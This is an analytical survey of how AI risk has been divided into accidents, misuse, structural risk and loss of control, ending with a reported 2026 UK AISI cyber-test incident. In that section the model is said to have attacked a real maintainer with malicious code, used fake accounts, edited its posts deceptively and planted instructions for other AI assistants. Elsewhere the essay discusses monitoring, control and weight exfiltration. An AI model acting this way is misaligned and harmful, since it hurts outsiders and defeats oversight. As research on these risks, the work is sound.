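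Sharkey suggested putting all these events on one scale, from a self-driving car that crashes, through a household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner, to a superintelligence that destroys civilisation because its goal was badly chosen. A sceptic and a believer could then agree that accidents are worth preventing and disagree only about how large they might become. The word "accident" would also make it clear to newcomers that a robot need not be evil to cause harm. An official who feared ridicule could bring up accidents at a meeting where mentioning human extinction might end the discussion.

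One reader replied that AI researchers might agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of self-driving cars. Safety advocates could then claim broad support for a programme about superintelligence that the same researchers would reject if they understood it. The advocates would seem less strange, but only because they had confused the two subjects. Other readers worried that "accident" sounded too small for a global catastrophe.

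The reader's objection is fair if the accidents at the two ends of the scale need different remedies. Better training might fix both the car and the superintelligence, in which case Sharkey's single scale would help. But engineers can examine a crashed car and repair the next one, whereas a superintelligence might not let them try again. Sharkey's scale measures a system's capability and the harm it does, but not whether anyone can still correct it, which is what distinguishes loss of control from an ordinary accident.

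### Bad actors in Oxford

In February 2018, twenty months after the founding document on accidents, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the one on misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They defined malicious use loosely, as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and contrasted it with AI safety, which they took to be about unintended harm. Their subject included both attacks with AI and attacks on other people's AI, which combined the two parts of the 2016 footnote.

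"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divided the threats by target into digital, physical and political security. In digital security, it predicted that AI would help with spear phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. A fraudster had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones, but AI might let him send many convincing ones. Physical attacks might use drones, perhaps thousands at a time, which no human team could steer. Political threats included propaganda, faked videos and surveillance, and the likely attacker was often a government. This returned to Wiener's worry about rulers, though with much weaker machines than Dubarle had imagined.

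Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. They noted that most AI researchers in one survey expected AI to exceed people at all the tasks surveyed within fifty years, but they placed the consequences outside their main scope. The 2016 paper had also avoided superintelligence. Accidents and misuse therefore became practical research subjects by leaving out superintelligence, which had originally connected them. Neither programme covered Bostrom's directors, who own an obedient superintelligence and use it against everybody else.

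The authors also excluded "system-level threats" that arise between people who mean no harm, such as competitors neglecting safety to stay ahead or fast autonomous weapons pushing conflicts out of control. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them for other work. Their terms were still a little unsettled, since they described biased algorithms as an unintentional form of misuse.

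The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which brought in specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Most had little to do with reward hacking, but they could suggest methods their fields already used to deal with enemies, such as red teams (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and rules for reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. The report also recommended that researchers consider, before publishing, what a criminal could do with their results.

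Some researchers worked on both accidents and misuse, so the division did not come from a quarrel between two groups. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both the accidents paper and the misuse report. Yampolskiy also helped write the report, and he and Drexler attended the workshop. Some remedies also applied to both problems. One proposed chip would prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original. It was meant to keep such models from people who would misuse them, but it would also hinder an AI that was trying to copy itself to another computer.

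### What happens before the last step

In February 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticized the two-part division in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, calling it "a prevailing approach in the field" (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Dafoe had co-written the misuse report, and the new article took up the system-level threats that report had left out. The two argued that both headings direct attention to the last step before a harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system goes wrong. Policymakers then try to deter the person or improve how engineers work, and may overlook earlier steps where they could do more.

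Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Armies moved to the front by train on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise and could not easily mobilise only part of their forces. A government that waited to see what its neighbour intended risked having its troops arrive too late. On this account, even leaders who mainly wanted to defend themselves had a reason to act before they were sure, so the railways made war more likely without any misuse or accident. They acknowledged that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the mechanism is clear either way.

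They gave a similar account of nuclear weapons. Each side in a nuclear standoff needs some missiles that would survive a first attack, so that it can threaten to strike back. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and missiles, a government might fire its missiles in a crisis for fear of losing them. AI would have helped cause the war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

These examples show technology changing the pressures on people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash of early 2018 to show existing pressures making a technology more dangerous. One of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its fragile vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision. But engineers had turned the brake off because they feared a car that kept stopping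 would look worse than competitors' cars. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

The crash does not fit the 2016 definition of an accident well. Amodei and colleagues had in mind accidents caused by a wrong objective, careless training or a mistake in building the system, but here people switched off a safety device to impress their boss. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five accident problems with real cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks do not cover.

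To judge when a "structural perspective" is useful, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking whether the risk would stay about the same if a single person or organisation behaved differently. They compared such cases to an avalanche, where knowing why the slope became so steep may help more than knowing who set it off.

An invented example shows what the test measures. Suppose ten laboratories each accept a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster every year, for fear of falling behind. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If one cautious laboratory closes, the chance falls only to about 60 per cent. If all ten halve their yearly risk, it falls to about 39 per cent. In this example, persuading one director to be careful reduces the risk far less than an agreement among all ten.

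The Uber crash meets this test less clearly than the railways do. If one manager had insisted on keeping the automatic braking on, the pedestrian would probably have lived. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could answer that another team under the same pressure would have taken a different dangerous shortcut, but that claim is about many cars over several years, not this death. An investigator can reasonably blame both the decision and the pressure behind it.

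Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people concerned with misuse turned to experts in fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can be used to cure or to kill, while those concerned with accidents turned to machine learning engineers. They wanted historians and social scientists to join them, because these scholars often study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. They also wanted countries to share rules, and cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree on them. Google DeepMind later made structural risk one of its four categories of danger from AI.

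### Krueger's complaint

The AI researcher David Krueger thought that adding a third perspective was not enough. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, published on 30 January 2023, Krueger (2023) asked people to stop dividing existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad) into accidents and misuse without suitable caveats. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly, without paying for the risks they imposed on others. He thought that calling a resulting disaster an "accident" made it sound unpredictable, when people had seen it coming and had not taken it seriously enough. "Misuse" suggested a villain who wanted to destroy the world, which he thought almost nobody wants. In his view, most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

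For example, suppose the electricity company's engineers had warned the managers that the system might meet its target by disconnecting customers, and the managers switched it on anyway to save money. The managers didn't want a blackout, so they have not misused the system, but they can hardly say the blackout surprised them. Sebastian Farquhar, another author of the 2018 misuse report, wrote in the comments that harm from this kind of negligence would lie between the two categories.

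The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought the word "structural" did suggest that nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that talk of accidents led people to believe that developers only needed to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that discourage care.

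Krueger's post says both that developers "should have known better" and that most of the danger is structural. Shah had found a real tension between these claims, but they are compatible. In the example of the ten laboratories, each director may deserve blame for taking a 1 per cent chance with other people's lives, even though closing one laboratory would barely change the total risk. Krueger compared the problem to climate change, where a company can be at fault for its emissions even if it cannot stop the warming alone.

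Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, defended the distinction because newcomers often confuse the two kinds of risk. He asked Krueger to imagine two cases in which an AI kills everyone, one where the people who turned it on didn't want this and one where they did. Byrnes said that ordinary listeners often assume he means the second, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. A commenter called lc reported the same misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had encountered it two decades earlier, when people kept asking him about al-Qaeda programmers. Speakers clearly need a way to say that nobody intended the harm, and the word "accident" does this briefly.

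Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He allowed that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had to explain that misuse was not the only danger. He later added that his main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a complete list.

On that narrower point Byrnes agreed with him. He described a war in which two countries use AIs that do as their generals wish, and everybody dies in the crossfire. This could happen without any AI malfunctioning or either country being malicious. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, considered a person who tries to become dictator with an AI he cannot control. Bensinger would classify this as an accident, because the man's intentions don't change the result. But they matter for prevention. If he built the AI because he wanted to become dictator, keeping him from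 getting the computers would also have prevented the accident.

### Who is accountable

A few months later, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published *TASRA* (2023), a classification that includes knowing neglect. They used a fault tree, a method from safety engineering in which each question divides all the remaining possibilities so that none is left out. They asked whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. They admitted that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

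| Type | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution | Trading programs from many firms interact and set off a crash |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Makers who did not foresee how far the effects would reach | A company's test collection of machine-written hate speech leaks and spreads |
| 3. Worse than expected | Makers who expected a large benefit | An email assistant learns that anxious users rely on it more |
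| 4. Wilful indifference | Makers who do not care enough about the harm | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals | Someone loads a delivery drone with explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | Governments | A state uses AI in war |

Most people would call the second and third types accidents. The fifth and sixth are misuse, and the fourth is close to Krueger's complaint. The first type is structural. Critch and Russell criticised Yampolskiy for assuming that the creators of a system share one intention, because several AIs with different makers can cause harm that none of the makers intended. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs briefly erased more than a trillion dollars from the value of the American stock market. Sharkey had listed the same event as an AI accident. One trading firm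 might not have prevented the crash by improving its own program, which is a reason to prefer the newer label, "structural".

For a catastrophe of the first type, they imagined a "production web". Companies buy software to help managers, and it gradually replaces them. Firms that keep human staff are slower and more expensive, so they fail or automate too. Automated mines, factories and shipping companies then trade mainly with each other and no longer need human workers or customers. For a while everyone enjoys cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies are using up water, farmland and oxygen, they rely on the companies too heavily to shut them down without great hardship. The scenario is a modern version of Čapek's factories and Cade's mechanical ministers, but without a revolt or a single machine in charge.

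The story also shows that the classification does not separate loss of control from other dangers. People cannot stop the production web, which is a case of the first type. An AI assistant that prevents its user from switching it off would belong to the third type if its makers meant well, and to the fourth if they knew about the problem and sold it anyway, though it might behave identically in both cases. Because the classification depends on what the makers knew and wanted, it is more useful to a court or a regulator than to an engineer, who would want to know how the assistant resists being switched off. Critch and Russell proposed that governments regulate algorithms somewhat as they regulate food and drugs.

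Even a regulator would struggle to tell the third and fourth types apart before a disaster. In the story about wilful indifference, worried employees bring in an outside auditor, who finds no fault because the software is too opaque to examine. While software remains this opaque, a company can avoid the charge of indifference by deliberately not finding out whether its software does harm. Critch and Russell concluded that companies need AI systems whose decisions people can understand.

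### Is "structural risk" a useful category?

Krueger had recommended *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, as a good introduction to structural risk. The post draws heavily on Zwetsloot and Dafoe and treats structure as a way of looking at a risk, not as a separate kind of risk. For example, one can treat the Uber crash as an accident and also examine the incentives behind it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, because structure may play some part in any of it. Yet Krueger had written that the "large majority" of it was structural, which is a use of the idea that the post advises against.

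The post still lists two groups of dangers that a structural view helps to reveal. In the first, incentives lead people to use AI dangerously, as at Uber. In the second, AI contributes to a harm, such as nuclear war, that may not itself involve AI. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, as the authors acknowledged.

A commenter objected that calling the Uber crash even partly an accident was too generous, since the engineers must have known that turning off the brake made the car less safe. The post's author partly agreed, and now thought that sorting risks into accidents, misuse and structure was mostly an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". It required deciding whether a disaster was "mostly" due to incompetence, malice or incentives, and nobody had said what "mostly" meant. The author kept only the advice to remember that all three can be at work, often together.

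This is good advice for investigating a particular disaster. It is less helpful to a government deciding in advance whom to hire and what to forbid, because the government needs police to deal with malice, engineers to deal with incompetence, and laws that bind all competitors to deal with bad incentives.

The discussion under the post ends with a list of legal grades of fault, which are finer than "accident" and "misuse". A person may intend a harm, or know that it will follow from something else he wants. He may be reckless and accept a known chance of it, or negligent and fail to notice a chance he should have noticed. On this list, the harm is an accident only if he could not have been expected to know. Krueger's selfish developers would most likely count as reckless. The grades are harder to apply to the governments of 1914, because each grade describes one person's state of mind, and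 the railway timetables put pressure on all the governments together.

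## How laboratories and governments use the categories, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the year Krueger objected to "accident" and "misuse" as a complete list, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, listed four categories. They were malicious use; an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems; organizational risks, meaning accidents in complicated institutions; and rogue AIs, which people cannot control. The paper described their causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively.

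"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) proposes different remedies for each cause. Against malicious use, it recommends better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. Its examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a drug-design program that researchers altered in 2022 to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The program generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. For an AI race, the paper recommends safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For careless organizations it recommends audits, several layers of defence and good information security, and for rogue AIs mainly technical research.

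Loss of control comes under at least three of these headings. Releasing an uncontrolled agent on purpose counts as malicious use. Armies and companies might hand decisions to machines to keep up, as Cade had expected, and this comes under the race. A system that seeks power or drifts from its original goal is a rogue AI. Risks are sometimes grouped more by remedy than by motive. A research team that publishes a biological AI model out of enthusiasm appears under malicious use, presumably because restricting access would help against both the team's recklessness and the terrorist who exploits it. Theft of a model by criminals appears under organizational risks, where the remedy is better security. This grouping is practical, but readers must look through several chapters to find everything the list covers about loss of control.

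### Six documents compared

Official documents divide the dangers in other ways. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which divides risk into four areas. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the companies' own rules for the safeguards a model needs, and the table gives the 2025 version of each. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is not binding.

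| Document | How it divides the risks | Where loss of control comes | What a category triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Intentional misuse; unintended issues of control | Second heading | Nothing binding; signatories agree to study the risks together |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | Misalignment | Separate defences for misuse and misalignment; the other two are out of scope |
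| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Mainly self-improvement | "High" capability requires safeguards before release, "critical" capability also during development |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Mainly automated research | Stricter security and limits on use; for automated research, also a written case about misaligned goals |
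| EU code of practice | Weapons of those four kinds; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Its own entry | Assessment, mitigation and a report to the EU's AI Office, for all four |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Malfunctions | Nothing |

The Bletchley wording separates misuse from loss of control but leaves a gap between them. If someone deliberately releases an AI that nobody can control, the result is not clearly one of the declaration's "unintended issues of control", because the release was intentional.

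The two company frameworks start from what a model can do. A model able to break into an electricity company would reach OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold whether a criminal gives the order or the model acts without one. A company can therefore test for a capability without guessing who will use it. It still has to know whom it is defending against, so OpenAI's framework later lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. Anthropic has put some of its analysis of misalignment in separate reports. One of these, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, has its own threat model and covers the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason in ways people cannot read.

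In a 2026 statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". Safeguards that begin at release are early enough to stop a criminal customer, who has no access before then, but a misaligned model could do harm while the company is still training it.

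The EU code is the only one of the six to give loss of control its own entry, defined as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But developers follow the same procedure for this as for weapons or manipulation. They must make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights. The code deliberately sets the same deadline whether a thief copies the model or the model copies itself, which is sensible because nobody may know in the first days which has happened.

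### Who has the bad intent

Several people who wrote DeepMind's plan had taken part in the earlier argument about categories. Rohin Shah had defended the word "accident" against Krueger, Sebastian Farquhar had said that negligence fell between the two categories, and Allan Dafoe had helped write the structural objection. The plan splits the old category of accidents in two.

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that it will. Their definition of structural risks is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, but it also covers changes to a single AI system.

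DeepMind chose this division because the defences differ. To guard against malicious users, it first tests whether a model could help with something seriously harmful, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. If it could, the company trains the model to refuse such requests, watches for users who try to get round the refusal, limits access to vetted customers and protects the weights from theft. Red teams then try to defeat these measures, with extra advantages because real attackers might put in more effort. A company can argue that a model is safe from misuse either because it lacks the dangerous ability or because the red teams found the safeguards strong enough.

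Refusal training is little help when the AI is the adversary, because it relies on the untrusted system to do the refusing. DeepMind's first line of defence is to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. This requires people, helped by other AI systems, to judge work that may be too difficult for them to check alone. For the second line of defence, engineers assume that this training has failed and treat the model as they would an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

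Monitoring and access control therefore appear in both sets of defences, in one to keep dangerous users away from the model and in the other to keep a dangerous model away from computers, money and its own weights. Checking every customer's identity would do nothing about the second problem. The division by intent is thus better supported than the defences' shared names suggest.

The line between misalignment and mistakes is harder to draw because it depends on what the system knows. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. This is a mistake, and ordinary testing and gradual deployment should make it rare. The system in the January blackout, which disconnected four million homes to avoid overloading any line, would count as misaligned if it knew that its developers did not want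 this. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias from training, and even cases where training has led a model to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. Under this definition, many accidents of the 2016 kind count as misalignment, and "bad intent" no longer requires anything like malice.

Both main definitions also use the developer's intent as the standard, so again neither covers the shipping directors with their obedient superintelligence. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are not exhaustive, and a company's engineers are poorly placed to defend the world against their own directors, but a government that copied the scheme would need to add this case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* covers it better because its malicious use category includes powerful people who use AI for censorship and surveillance to concentrate power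 irreversibly.

The areas can combine, as in an example from DeepMind's plan in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. DeepMind expects that using the defences from both areas will serve developers well, and leaves defences designed for such combinations to future work. But each set of defences can miss these cases. A filter that looks for users making harmful requests may allow a conversation in which the AI makes the request and the user agrees. An engineer who has cut off the model's network access may forget that the model can still talk to someone who has a password.

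In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expected most real risks to combine categories. They kept three causes, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and classed accidents, indifferent companies and races between developers as "amplifiers", which make every kind of risk worse. Krueger's reckless company therefore needs no category between misuse and accident, because its recklessness can add to either. The drawback is that a regulator who wants to punish recklessness will find it listed as an amplifier rather than a cause.

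### The test of July 2026

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, became an unplanned test of these categories. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack a "cyber range", a simulated network containing a protected piece of data for them to find. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

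In the worst case, Mythos 5 looked for a way into the range through software that real people maintained. It submitted malicious code to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

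AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. It wanted to find the limit of what the models could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such an instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, since in other runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

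### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had written during the attack that the maintainer was a "persona", a character in the exercise. If it had good reason to treat him as one, the attack looks more like a misunderstanding than a willingness to hurt people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the episode.

A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access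 answered the model's commands. They tested nine different numbers of insertions, from none to 16, running the task 25 times with each, for a total of 225 runs per model. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section stating that it must not attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. AISI found those three runs worrying, but the fall from 25 is just as informative, because evidence that a real person would suffer had made no difference to whether it continued.

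Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Another was that he could not be real because a fair exercise would never require an attack on a real person, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues called this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning bent towards a conclusion that lets the task continue. They thought training that rewards finished tasks might have encouraged it, but they didn't have the training details needed to check.

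Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people, but the result depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

A second experiment tested eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and four others in between 0.3 and 8 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's result is hard to interpret because it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested.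 Mythos 5 suspected this in just 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at recognising a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Which category the incident fits

AISI asked Mythos 5 to attack a network built for the test, and AISI had permission to remove the model's filters, so nobody misused the model. AISI removed the filters partly to learn what a criminal could do with Mythos 5, but the test also exposed strangers to the danger of a model acting outside human control.

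The open internet connection and the faulty prompts were human errors. Hendrycks and colleagues would class them as organizational risks. The remedies they list for such risks, including several layers of defence, match what AISI has since promised. DeepMind's four areas have no obvious place for these errors, because its "mistakes" area covers mistakes made by the AI. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and noticed the attack only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

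The model's own choices come closest to misalignment. Whether it "knowingly" caused harm is uncertain, and the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against inferring bad intent from a bad action alone. In one of its examples, a Claude model invented search results and appeared to be deceiving, but it turned out to have treated the material it was given as an attempt to manipulate it. The replays provide better evidence than the action alone. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer when asked but did not act on it, which fits DeepMind's broad sense of knowing. If one rejects that sense, the definition of a mistake doesn't fit either, because a campaign with several fake identities is hard to describe as a short sequence of outputs.

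The incident was not loss of control in the strict sense, because staff ended every run within an hour of the alert and no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Like Wiener's bottle manufacturer, AISI could stop its machines but did not know that it needed to. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI afterwards searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour.

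The choice of label affects who has to fix the problem. Anthropic had its own incidents that July, when its models broke into outside systems during tests run with another company. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The trade publication Forkast reports that Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed both the company's incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The first description makes the fix mainly a job for the people who configure networks, while the second also involves the people who train the models.

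UK AISI now deals with the two sides separately. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and treats the model's alignment as a further question. This is the same order as DeepMind's second line of defence, and it means nobody needs to settle what Mythos 5 knew before disconnecting it from the internet.

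### American and Chinese texts

American government texts mostly treat misuse and loss of control separately. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 discusses cyberattacks and weapons under national security, but puts research on controlling AI systems in its chapter on innovation. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lists three routes to catastrophe: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Under certain conditions, a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger, not its developer, and injured nobody, so a similar episode in California would probably not have to be reported.

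In Congress, AISI's disclosure became an argument for the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill. Forkast quotes Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, as saying on 6 August that the findings made it much more urgent to pass the bill that year. The bill's title suggests that it addresses machines people cannot stop, but AISI's problem was a different one.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, divides risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its applications or in the wider effects of those applications. It mentions AI that might one day compete with people for control. But it also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might obtain from an AI model. Most Western laboratories would call this misuse, and the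 model may be working exactly as its developers intended. Chinese and American officials who agreed to cooperate on loss of control would need to check that they meant the same thing by the term.

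## Has the separation improved priorities?

Chinese and American officials have reason to agree on what "loss of control" means only if the category is useful to them. Separating it from misuse might improve safeguards, direct money and researchers to where they can do the most good, or help voters and officials understand their choices. On safeguards, there are good arguments and some documented cases. On where money and researchers go, there are surveys and document counts, but they only roughly fit the question. There is little evidence on public understanding.

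### The case for keeping the dangers apart

People who fear misuse want an AI system that sometimes refuses its user, while those who fear loss of control want one that people can always correct. In the blackout example, a more obedient system would also obey the employee with a grudge, but one that judged for itself which commands were legitimate might one day reject the engineers' order to stop. An engineer told only to make the system "safe" does not know whether to make it more or less obedient.

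A remedy for one danger, whether misuse or loss of control, can make the other worse. This is a better argument for separating them than DeepMind's observation that checks on customers do nothing about a misaligned model, because a remedy that worsens the other danger can cause a disaster, while an ineffective one wastes money.

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a similar conflict over agency, meaning how far a system pursues goals on its own. A system with little agency is less likely to take over, but it cannot resist a user who wants to do harm. A very capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, but it would also be much harder to stop if its makers had got its other goals wrong.

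The distinction also draws attention to harm that nobody intends. People think of villains without prompting, as Byrnes found when listeners kept assuming that he meant a murderous programmer. No malicious user was behind AISI's incident of July 2026.

Most critics accept these points. Krueger mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as a complete list of risks, and later critics have worried about the effects of separate teams, budgets and methods developing for each danger.

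### What obedience makes possible

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing one danger can increase the other. Their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding enough to be close to superintelligence. Like Bostrom, they expect a misaligned AGI to have a reason to seize power whatever its goal. The usual remedy is alignment, which in the narrow sense means making the system try to do what its designers or users want. But an AGI powerful enough to overpower humanity could, once aligned, do so for its designers or users.

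A would-be dictator needs a machine that will reliably carry out a long plan, and alignment provides one. Yudkowsky had set aside the threat from terrorists because nobody knew how to direct a superintelligence, but that reason would no longer hold once alignment research succeeded.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inescapable. Another philosopher, Simon Friederich, had argued that a fully aligned AGI by definition does whatever its operators want. They reply that this depends on whom it is aligned with. If it is aligned with a company's board, everyone outside the board is exposed to misuse. Aligning it with every being whose interests matter morally would leave nobody exposed. With extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky attempted something similar for humanity.

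Alignment can also be partial, perhaps enough to prevent a takeover but too little for a dictator's purposes. Or it can be static, so that the system keeps its original goals even if its owners change theirs. Such a system is harder to use for new crimes, but its goals may stop matching what people want. The two philosophers therefore treat the conflict as a trade-off whose size depends on the technique.

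| Technique | What it does | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view of its effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model on human ratings or written principles to be helpful, honest and harmless | Probably increases it. Helpfulness and honesty make a better accomplice. Harmlessness works against this, but users get round it and cheap retraining can remove it |
| Representation engineering | Inserts patterns into a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | Probably increases it. The same method can make a model dishonest, though for now it needs access to the model's internals |
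| Corrigibility | Keeps a system open to correction from outside | Makes it easier, since people who can correct the system can also repurpose it |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route to misuse, though a badly chosen goal may become harder to change |
| AI control | Limits and monitors a model without assuming that it is aligned | Promising, but hard to achieve without other drawbacks |

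These judgments come from a reading of the technical literature, and the two philosophers call the matter "necessarily speculative". But they cite some support from inside the laboratories. The Anthropic researchers who introduced training from written principles acknowledged in 2022 that the method would also make harmful systems easier to train.

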